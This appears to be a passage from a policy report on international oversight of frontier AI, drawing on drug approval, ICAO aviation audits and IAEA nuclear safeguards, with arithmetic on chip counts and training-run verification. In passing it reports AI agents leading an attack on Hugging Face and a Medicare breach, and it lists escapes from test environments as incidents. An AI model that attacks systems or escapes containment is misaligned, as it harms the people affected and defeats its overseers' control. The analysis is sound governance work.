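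One reply is that an authority can ask a narrower question than whether a model is safe. It can measure whether a model can take over a defended network without help, and a tripwire needs only that. Medicines regulators also use substitute measures. They often approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Such measures can mislead. The drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol but increased deaths. A simulated network is a substitute for a real one, so institutes would need to keep checking whether scores in the simulation match what happens in real incidents.

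Changes to the product are a smaller obstacle. The FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), although each has a specific medical purpose. For a general-purpose model, the authority could approve a particular version together with its tools and safeguards, and require a new application when any of these changes substantially. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model after publication, since its users have no reason to apply.

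Critics also disagree about what regulators should approve. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that FDA methods fit best when a company applies AI to a particular task, because a regulator can then check whether the product is safe and works. It warns that the problems with approving the underlying model may be intractable. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to approve the model itself, then separately approve high-risk uses. AI Now's argument is convincing for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot. It is weaker for the dangers that worried the Venice signatories, because someone planning to attack a power grid with a model would not seek approval for that use.

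Timing is another point of dispute. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug approval developed over most of a century. The American law of 1906 only let the government remove bad products from sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works was not required until 1962. They suggest that registration and reporting could teach AI regulators enough to run an approval system later, but concede that this gradual approach fails if the first disaster is hard to recover from. *Certified Safe* takes a middle position, arguing that approval deserves serious consideration and listing seven steps to make it workable, three of them urgent.

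Like registration at release, approval before sale would not have covered the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The closest equivalent in medicine is the earlier clearance a company needs from the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people. An AI authority could require permission before a developer runs a highly capable model as an agent, even inside the company. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs. They point out that these runs use so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice an unreported run.

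## Auditing national authorities: the aviation precedent

The Venice body would mostly examine other regulators, unlike medicines regulators, which examine companies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has done this in aviation since 1999. It writes minimum standards and sends teams to check whether each national authority applies them. It doesn't inspect airlines or manufacturers, and it can't ground aircraft.

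### Standards that a state may decline

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, in December 1944. Three of its articles matter most for an AI body:

- **Article 37:** States promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO writes the common standards.
- **Article 38:** A state may depart from a standard if it tells ICAO at once how its own rules differ.
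- **Article 33:** Each state must recognise the certificates and licences that other states issue for their aircraft and crews, provided the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

Under Article 33, a Kenyan airliner can land in Paris without French engineers certifying it again. Kenya loses that right if its rules fall below the minimum, so it has a commercial reason to maintain them.

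A rule like Article 38 would make an AI agreement easier to join, because a government could sign it and openly decline one measure. But the rule depends on states reporting where they depart from the agreed standards. Just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for reporting these differences, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024. An AI body should therefore not assume that a state complies because it has reported no differences.

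The convention covers only civil aircraft. Exempting military aircraft does less harm than exempting military AI would, because a state can't easily pass off an airliner as a military aircraft.

### What the auditors check

For decades ICAO wrote standards and left states to apply them. Accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s, and in 1999 it began compulsory audits. The state first sends information about its aviation system. Auditors then visit and work through a list of questions, 790 of them in the edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each unsatisfactory answer produces a finding, which stays open until ICAO has seen evidence that the state has fixed the problem. The state's score is a simple percentage:

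effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The questions cover eight "critical elements" of a working authority. The table shows the average scores of 159 states, with a possible equivalent of each element for AI.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Equivalent for an AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | Officials have a legal right to see models, staff and records |
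| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | Rules define which models developers must register and test |
| 3. State system and functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | An authority exists, with enough money and rules on conflicts of interest |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | Its evaluators can test a model without the developer's help |
| 5. Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | They have written procedures, computers and secret tests |
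| 6. Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% | The authority examines safety cases before it accepts them |
| 7. Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | It keeps checking developers afterwards, including their internal use |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | It makes developers fix what it finds |

States have improved more on paper than in practice. Scores for laws, organisation, staff and guidance (elements 1 to 5) rose by an average of 9.6 points in ten years, while those for approvals, surveillance and fixing problems (6 to 8) rose by 3.7. An AI audit could easily show the same pattern, with every member adopting a register but few ever ordering a developer to do anything.

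ICAO announced in July 2026 that the overall world average had reached 69% in 2025. South Africa had a preliminary score of 95.12% in April 2026, the eighth highest in the world, according to Deneys, a South African law firm. The 2024 average for resolving safety issues was 70% in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region and 36% in West and Central Africa. ICAO has never audited six states, among them Somalia, Yemen and South Sudan. Anyone can look up a state's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare it with the world average.

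Staffing is the main obstacle. About 45% of states don't make sure their aviation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays more. AI authorities would have even more trouble, since they would compete for evaluators with some of the world's richest companies.

One weakness of the score is that every question counts equally, so failing one of 790 lowers a state's score by only about 0.13 percentage points, however important the question is. ICAO now calculates a separate score for the questions that affect flight safety most. An AI audit could go further and fail any authority that lacks a legal right to examine a model or to stop its use.

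ICAO issues a "significant safety concern" for the most serious problems, where a state lets an airline, for example, keep operating below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO gives the full technical details to all its members so that they can decide how to protect themselves. It can also send a state a mandatory request for information. If the state answers late or incompletely, ICAO can record that as a finding or even a significant safety concern. An AI body would benefit from the same rule, because otherwise a state could avoid a bad result by not replying.

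Audits are slow and expensive. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and related activities in 2025, with seven others postponed. At that rate, each member would get one about every ten years. Auditors recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985 old ones. ICAO sees a need to consider time limits for old results but has not decided on any. An AI body would have far fewer important authorities to audit, perhaps ten at first, and could visit each one every year. It would need to, because a developer can replace its best model several times between audits held ten years apart.

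### The penalties come from states

The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities in 1992, seven years before ICAO began its audits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a country in Category 1 if its authority meets ICAO's standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can't start new services to the United States, though they can usually continue existing ones under closer inspection. One country with a large market therefore began enforcing international standards before ICAO audited compliance with them.

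The European Union bans airlines outright. In 2002 Switzerland, which is not an EU member, barred the Egyptian carrier Flash Airlines over safety defects, but French travellers didn't know this when one of its aircraft crashed in January 2004, killing all 148 people on board. The EU set up a common public list of banned airlines in 2006. The list had 154 airlines after its June 2026 update (Delpero, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*, 2026). The EU can ban every airline from a country if it judges that the national authority can't oversee them (Euro Weekly News, *Which airlines you should not fly with in 2026, according to EU*, 2026).

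Thailand shows how national penalties can follow an international audit. In March 2015, after an audit, ICAO gave the Thai authority 90 days to correct its oversight of airlines. It then put a public red flag beside Thailand's name, as it had for 12 other countries, according to GantNews. Japan had already stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017 (Flight Safety Foundation, *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’*, 2017), but the FAA didn't restore Category 1 until 2025.

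ICAO supplied a finding that other governments trusted. The foreign restrictions then threatened Thai airlines' growth, which gave the Thai government a strong reason to act. An AI body could work the same way without the power to punish, as long as the countries with the largest markets acted on its findings.

### Did the audits make flying safer?

There is fairly good evidence that audits improve authorities. ICAO audited some states more than once between 2014 and 2024. Scores rose in 50 of the repeat audits, by 20.8 points on average, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3 points, for an overall average gain of about five points. Individual states can improve much faster. Nigeria went from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But states know the questions in advance, so part of the gain may come from learning how to pass, and the 39 declines suggest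 that an authority can deteriorate badly between audits.

It is harder to show that better authorities led to fewer crashes. ICAO applied the lowest annual fatal-accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to later traffic and found that there had been far fewer accidents than that rate would have produced. But aircraft, navigation and pilot training also improved in those years. The audits began everywhere at about the same time, so there are no unaudited countries to use as a comparison. ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors".

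Audits of airlines provide a second piece of evidence. Airlines on the register of the industry's own safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, according to IATA (the airlines' association) figures reported by InTravelReport (2026). Careful airlines may be more likely to join, though, so this doesn't prove that the audit made them safer. The industry audit also covers companies rather than the governments that ICAO audits.

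Fatal accidents are now too rare to show whether one country's new inspectors have made a difference. ICAO counted four in 2025 among 38 million flights by larger commercial aircraft, down from ten in 2024. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people. An AI body would have the same difficulty with catastrophes, so it should judge its members by more frequent events, such as escapes from test environments and late incident reports.

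### Investigating without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out how states investigate aircraft accidents. An investigation's only purpose is to prevent another accident, and investigators may not assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative with access to the evidence. The lead country should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if it can. Courts can still hold people responsible in separate proceedings, so that pilots and engineers have less reason to hide their mistakes from investigators.

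Under the same rules for AI, Australia would have led the investigation into the Medicare breach, with a right to evidence from OpenAI and an American official on the team. METR and Redwood Research had no right to evidence when they examined the attack on Hugging Face, and depended on OpenAI's invitation. Keeping the investigation separate from any prosecution would also make companies more willing to report incidents.

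Many states find these rules hard to follow. Only 44% have an independent investigation authority, and 41% have arrangements to keep safety investigations separate from judicial ones. Investigators finished 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 on time, but only 19% in Africa, according to UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. Smaller states would probably need help from the proposed body to investigate a frontier model at all.

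### How the 737 MAX passed

The greatest recent failure of this system involved one of its most respected authorities. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made it push a Lion Air aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

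The FAA had approved the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done many of the checks. American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf, because the FAA has too few engineers and the manufacturer knows the design best. As the project went on, the FAA delegated more of the checks, eventually including those on MCAS.

Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn were still working from the earlier description and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

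Other authorities mostly accepted the FAA's approval, as mutual recognition encourages, so its mistake spread to dozens of countries. After the first crash, the FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The FAA's own analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a correction, about 15 more of the aircraft would crash during the fleet's lifetime. No rule set in advance what level of estimated risk would require grounding the fleet.

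China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The EU and many others followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and may have had political reasons to move quickly, but its decision was right. Because each state controls its own airspace, other countries could correct the FAA's error without its consent.

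ICAO's audits gave no warning. The United States had scored well above the world average, and it had the laws, staff and procedures that the audit questions cover. But such an audit doesn't show whether officials understood a particular piece of software.

An AI authority that relies on developers' own evaluations is in a similar position, and it can take several precautions:

- It can keep the most important tests for its own staff or for evaluators it appoints, especially tests of new or poorly understood abilities. Boeing's checkers depended on Boeing for their careers.
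- It can require a new application whenever an approved model changes substantially. The FAA's problem with MCAS was partly that officials had assessed a version that no longer existed.
- It can decide beforehand which results require a halt, as the draft cyber tripwire does.

The proposed body's auditors should also do more than check an authority's procedures. They could choose one recent approval, ask for the full test records and have the authority repeat some of the tests in front of them. States that rely on another country's approval should keep the right to reject it. That right is less useful for AI than for aircraft, because an agent running abroad can still attack servers in a country that has blocked the model.

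### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization based partly on ICAO. It would certify countries, not companies or models, and the scheme would work in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI.
2. The organisation audits each country's rules and enforcement, and certifies those that meet the standards.
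3. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them AI chips.
4. After some time, a country must have these bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

Trager and colleagues intend the fourth step to solve a common problem with international penalties, which is that each government would like others to bear the cost of imposing them. A government that fails to impose the penalties would lose its own access to the market, so states could avoid enforcement only by acting together.

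The design also protects secrets better than an international inspectorate would. Developers would deal only with their national regulator, and the organisation would need to know only whether the regulator does its job. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Small states do something similar in aviation, sharing inspectors through regional bodies but remaining responsible for the results.

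The trade ban is the hardest part to apply. Customs officers can see where an aircraft comes from, but they cannot tell whether a car was designed with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues discuss a comparable problem with timber, which certifiers follow through every stage of the supply chain, and point out that digital products can carry marks of origin. Such marks would help with a model sold as a service, but much less with the code or engineering drawings that a model produces, because users can edit these freely. States could more easily begin by restricting direct access to models from uncertified countries.

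A national certificate can also hide a company's carelessness. The FAA's good reputation helped the 737 MAX gain acceptance abroad, and a certified AI authority could similarly give a dangerous model access to every member's market. But withdrawing a certificate would punish all of a country's developers for the failures of one. The organisation would need a smaller penalty, such as a public warning about a single developer, and members would need to be able to suspend one model quickly.

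Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of the first AI summit in November 2023. Three years later, no such organisation exists. Their proposal also allowed for a small group of countries to start first, and the American ratings of 1992 are a reason to take that route seriously.

### What aviation had in its favour

Airlines need foreign governments' permission to use their airports and airspace, and every crash makes passengers more nervous about flying. Airlines and governments therefore share a commercial interest in common safety rules. In frontier AI, developers and governments share this interest only in part. Developers want foreign customers and want to avoid different tests in each country, but an American company can train a model and use it internally without any other country's cooperation. The governments of the leading countries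 also regard AI, as they seldom do passenger jets, as a source of military and economic advantage over each other.

Aviation accidents are hard to hide, and flight recorders help investigators explain them. AI incidents can go unnoticed for weeks, as the Medicare breach did. Developers' logs could provide similar evidence to flight recorders, often in more detail, but only if the law requires companies to keep them and hand them over.

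Frontier AI has no equivalent of aviation's agreed engineering practice. Engineers had four decades of experience with powered flight when ICAO was founded, and now have twelve. They know how much load a wing must bear and how to test it. The Venice signatories acknowledged that AI safety has no such science yet. An AI body could therefore audit whether an authority follows the agreed tests, but not whether passing them makes a model safe. Ho and colleagues add that AI changes so quickly that an international organisation would struggle to keep its standards current. ICAO typically takes about two years to adopt a new standard.

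Power is also distributed differently in AI. In aviation, the countries with the largest markets mostly discipline smaller ones, such as Thailand. No government put the United States in a lower category after the 737 MAX crashes, though many grounded the aircraft. In AI, the US and Chinese authorities most need auditing, and their governments have the most power to retaliate. An ICAO-style audit would be easiest to introduce in countries such as Japan, Canada or South Korea, which have AI institutes and depend on foreign markets. It could improve their authorities and test the method, but most frontier models would remain outside it until the United States and China agreed to be audited.

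## Checking what states declare: the nuclear precedent

ICAO's audits can expose a weak aviation regulator, but its auditors don't expect governments to conceal aircraft. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for concealment. The IAEA checks whether states have declared all their nuclear material and whether any of it has gone missing. An AI body would face similar questions about chips and training runs if its members didn't trust each other's declarations.

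### Declarations, accounts and visits

The IAEA's statute, which took effect in 1957, required the agency to spread civilian nuclear technology and to make sure that nobody used its help for weapons. At first, inspectors saw only the material and reactors that a state had agreed to show them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, of all their nuclear material. In return, they may share in civilian technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

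Safeguards work in five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and facilities. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, it must send preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.
2. The state keeps its own accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains in each part of a facility.
3. Inspectors compare these accounts with the operator's records, then count and measure a sample of the material themselves.
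4. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.
5. Inspectors investigate anything that doesn't fit. The IAEA's 2001 edition of the glossary counts a broken seal or a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly, even if no material is known to be missing.

The accounts rest on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

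The answer is seldom exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The accounts could be off by 80 kg, enough for several bombs, even if no one had stolen anything. Large plants therefore need cameras and seals as well as good bookkeeping.

Sampling is more reliable where the material comes in separate items. If a store held 1,000 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium, a state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty eight of them. An inspector who measured 250 cans at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the eight. The IAEA's 2001 glossary calls this a "high" detection probability. The "low" level is 20%, which requires measuring 28 cans.

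### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors can't look for every missing gram, so the IAEA plans its work around "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into weapon components, and sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should notice a loss. The goals below come from the 2001 glossary. They allow more time for states in which the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared activity. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235.

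| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

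The IAEA's goals are a compromise, because a state with plutonium metal could finish its weapon components weeks before a monthly check. For the most dangerous material, the agency therefore aims only to find out soon afterwards.

The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Its budget is already tight, so any change leads to a political argument among the members who would have to pay for it. An AI body would have this argument far more often, because the equivalent quantity for AI keeps shrinking.

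### Iraq: the material nobody declared

Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared nuclear material, and the amounts matched its records. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors anywhere. These inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had visited regularly. The earlier inspectors had gone only to the places where Iraq said its material was.

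In 1995 a senior defector, Hussein Kamel, led inspectors to more evidence. Iraq had also planned in 1990 to take safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb from it within months, before nuclear material accounting would have revealed the loss.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. Under it, a state declares much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have a protocol in force. The protocol makes a secret programme harder to hide, but a state that intends to cheat can decline to sign.

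### North Korea: a false declaration

In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples, and chemical analysis showed that the country had separated plutonium on several occasions. American satellite pictures showed two sites that might hold undeclared waste. The IAEA asked to visit them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT.

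Safeguards detected North Korea's false declaration within a year, but the Security Council first responded with a resolution that urged the country to comply and imposed no penalties. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice. Under an AI treaty with the same clause, a state would have little reason to fear discovery late in a secret project, since it could withdraw and keep the model. States could require longer notice and keep the monitoring equipment running until the notice period ends, but they would still depend on one another to respond to a withdrawal.

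### Iran: inspectors shut out

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed a series of sanctions. A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits and, in 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

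The present crisis began on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared places. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. These dates come from an IAEA report as reprinted by the Iranian news site Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

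In the same report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of such material within a month, but by November it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months. The report doesn't show that Iran has used the uranium for weapons, but nobody outside Iran can rule this out by inspection.

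Iran blames the attacks for the lack of access. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had replied to such arguments in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

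Whoever is right about the law, the bombing left the inspectors unable to monitor the material. States that planned to attack or sabotage a forbidden AI project would risk the same result. A government that expects an attack also has less reason to give an international body the addresses of its data centres.

### From finding a violation to stopping it

The IAEA can report a violation but can do little about it. Its statute lets the board demand compliance, cut off technical help and suspend the state's membership. Beyond that, the board can only refer the case to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

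The Council has used this power unevenly. It could force inspections on Iraq because Iraq had lost a war, and it imposed sanctions on Iran after 2006 because all five permanent members then agreed. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. Ten weeks later the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

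The veto would be an even bigger obstacle for AI, because most frontier models come from the United States and China, which both hold one. An AI body that found a secret training run in either country could tell its other members, but it could not count on the Security Council to act.

The IAEA's coverage has the same gap. The five nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and they can later withdraw material from safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for that year covered only "selected facilities" in these states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspections only of particular items.

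If an AI body copied this arrangement, it would exempt the United States and China and inspect only about a tenth of the world's computing power in large AI clusters.

Other treaties are better models for checking great powers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile bases and permanently station inspectors outside one missile factory in each country. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, but inspections had worked between the rivals for years. The Chemical Weapons Convention holds every member, including the United States, Russia and China, to the same inspection rules.

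### A significant quantity of computing

An AI body could use chips as its equivalent of nuclear material. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Suppose the body wants to notice any undeclared training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that American lawmakers have used. A leading AI chip of the H100 generation can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, but during training it achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. Thirty days contain 2.592 million seconds, so:

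operations per chip in 30 days = 4 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (1.04 × 10^21) ≈ 96,000

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost $3 billion. With cooling, they would draw about 130 megawatts, as much as a small city. A state could hardly hide such a site from satellites or from its own electricity company.

But the number of chips needed falls quickly if the state is willing to wait longer or the methods improve. The table shows how many chips an equally capable model would need if the compute required kept falling tenfold every two years, the rate given earlier.

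| When the run starts | Operations needed | Chips for a 30-day run | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| In two years | 10^25 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| In four years | 10^24 | 960 | 320 | 79 |

Better chips reduce the numbers further. If a new chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, the 960 chips in the last row would become about 390, which would draw less than a megawatt and fit in an ordinary office building. The physics of plutonium does not change, so the IAEA can keep the same significant quantity for decades, but an AI body would have to revise its equivalent figure every year or so and inspect ever smaller sites. The estimates behind the table are uncertain, but even if progress were half as fast, the body would gain only a few years.

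This arithmetic explains why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

The detection goal would also have to be stricter than for nuclear material. Stolen plutonium still has to be made into a bomb, and inspectors who discover the theft may be able to get the material back. After a training run ends, the model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so inspectors would have to notice the run while it was under way. If they visited a site once every three months on an unpredictable date, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of being there during a 30-day run. For the largest sites, the body would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously.

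### Counting the chips

AI chips would be easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. Belfield compares the supply chain with the trade in sensitive nuclear goods: many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each nuclear good has between 6 and 59. Those few chip companies could give every new chip a unique number and record the first buyer. Owners would report each later sale, and inspectors would make random visits to check that the chips were at their registered locations.

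Sampling would keep inspection costs low. In a data centre that should hold 100,000 chips, an inspector who checks 230 at random has about a 90% chance of noticing if 1% (1,000 chips) are missing. A state that took 1% from each centre would need to do so at 96 centres to collect 96,000 chips, but in four years the 1,000 chips from one centre might be enough.

The register would start with a large gap, because companies have already sold millions of chips without registering them. Smuggling adds to the problem. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At the price used above, that is about 5,000 chips, or around a twentieth of today's significant quantity. One network of that size could not supply a secret frontier run now, but several might,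 and each would matter more as the significant quantity fell.

### Checking a declared training run

Knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are used for. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal guide to a 2024 paper on verification, separates three tasks: tracking chips, making sure that tracked chips are not training large models, and certifying evaluation results. The last two are harder because a state has to prove something about a secret computation without revealing it.

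Two large studies from July 2025 describe how it might do so. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assumed difficult conditions, including rapid improvements in algorithms and training that developers can spread over many small data centres. The studies share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is worth a little less than that of two unconnected teams. Put together, their methods would check a declared run roughly as follows:

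1. While the model trains, the developer regularly saves a copy of it, along with the program and data in use.
2. A device calculates a short code from each saved file and gives it to the other state. The code, called a cryptographic commitment, doesn't reveal the file. But if the developer later changes the file, the code will no longer match.
3. The other state picks a few stretches of the run at random. The developer sends the files for those stretches, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard.
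4. Computers there repeat each stretch to see whether it produces the next saved copy. They also run the other state's secret tests on the model.
5. Only the results leave the building, so neither side sees the other's model or tests.

This procedure shows that the declared run happened as described, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips. To check for one, Baker and colleagues propose using sensors to measure, for instance, a data centre's electricity use, and estimating from this how many operations it performed.

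The calculation is the same as for plutonium. A centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. If its owner declares runs totalling 6 × 10^25, the other 4.4 × 10^25 must be unused capacity, work for customers or something hidden. The method has the same weakness as nuclear accounting. A 5% error in the estimate of capacity would leave about 5 × 10^24 operations unexplained, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

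Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. The neutral data centre would have to keep out the intelligence services of both countries that built it. Repeating a stretch of training exactly is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different results each time. Engineers also have to show that a cheat could not prepare false data that passes the check.

The studies emphasize different places for the monitoring. Baker and colleagues say that security features inside the chips could eventually give the most exact record. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia's design and the United States Huawei's. New features would also take several years to reach enough chips. Devices outside the chips, such as monitors on network cables, can be simple enough for both sides to take apart,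 and a focused effort might produce them within months. These external devices look more practical for an agreement between rivals.

### What works today

The table pairs each part of nuclear safeguards with its nearest equivalent for AI. The judgements in the last column draw mainly on the two 2025 studies.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI equivalent | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of material and facilities | Declarations of chips, data centres and large training runs | Yes, but a declaration alone proves little |
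| Early notice of new facilities | Building plans and power contracts for new data centres | Yes |
| Material accounting | Chip register with random checks | Partly; new chips are much easier to trace than old ones |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-proof cases, network monitors and power sensors | Not yet to a standard that rivals would trust |
| Inspectors' measurements and samples | Repeating part of a training run; secret tests on the model | Only in research and trials |
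| Wider access under the Additional Protocol | Visits to undeclared sites, and interviews with staff | Yes, if states agree to them |
| Satellite pictures and trade data | The same, plus records of electricity use and large payments | Yes for big sites, poorly for small ones |
| Defectors and intelligence | Whistleblowers and intelligence | Yes, with uncertain results |

Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computing in data centres cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. For weapons that use AI, they expect verification to remain limited even then. Sharing knowledge of risks needs less new technology, but the state that shares it must accept that others may misuse that knowledge.

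Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. The nuclear record supports this view. A defector helped inspectors in Iraq, satellite pictures helped them in North Korea, and exiles revealed Iran's Natanz site. A large AI project would also involve many engineers, any of whom might reveal it. But a government that controls its citizens closely can frighten most of them into silence, so these methods would expose one rival more than the other. Harack and colleagues therefore doubt that states should rely on personnel alone to verify an agreement.

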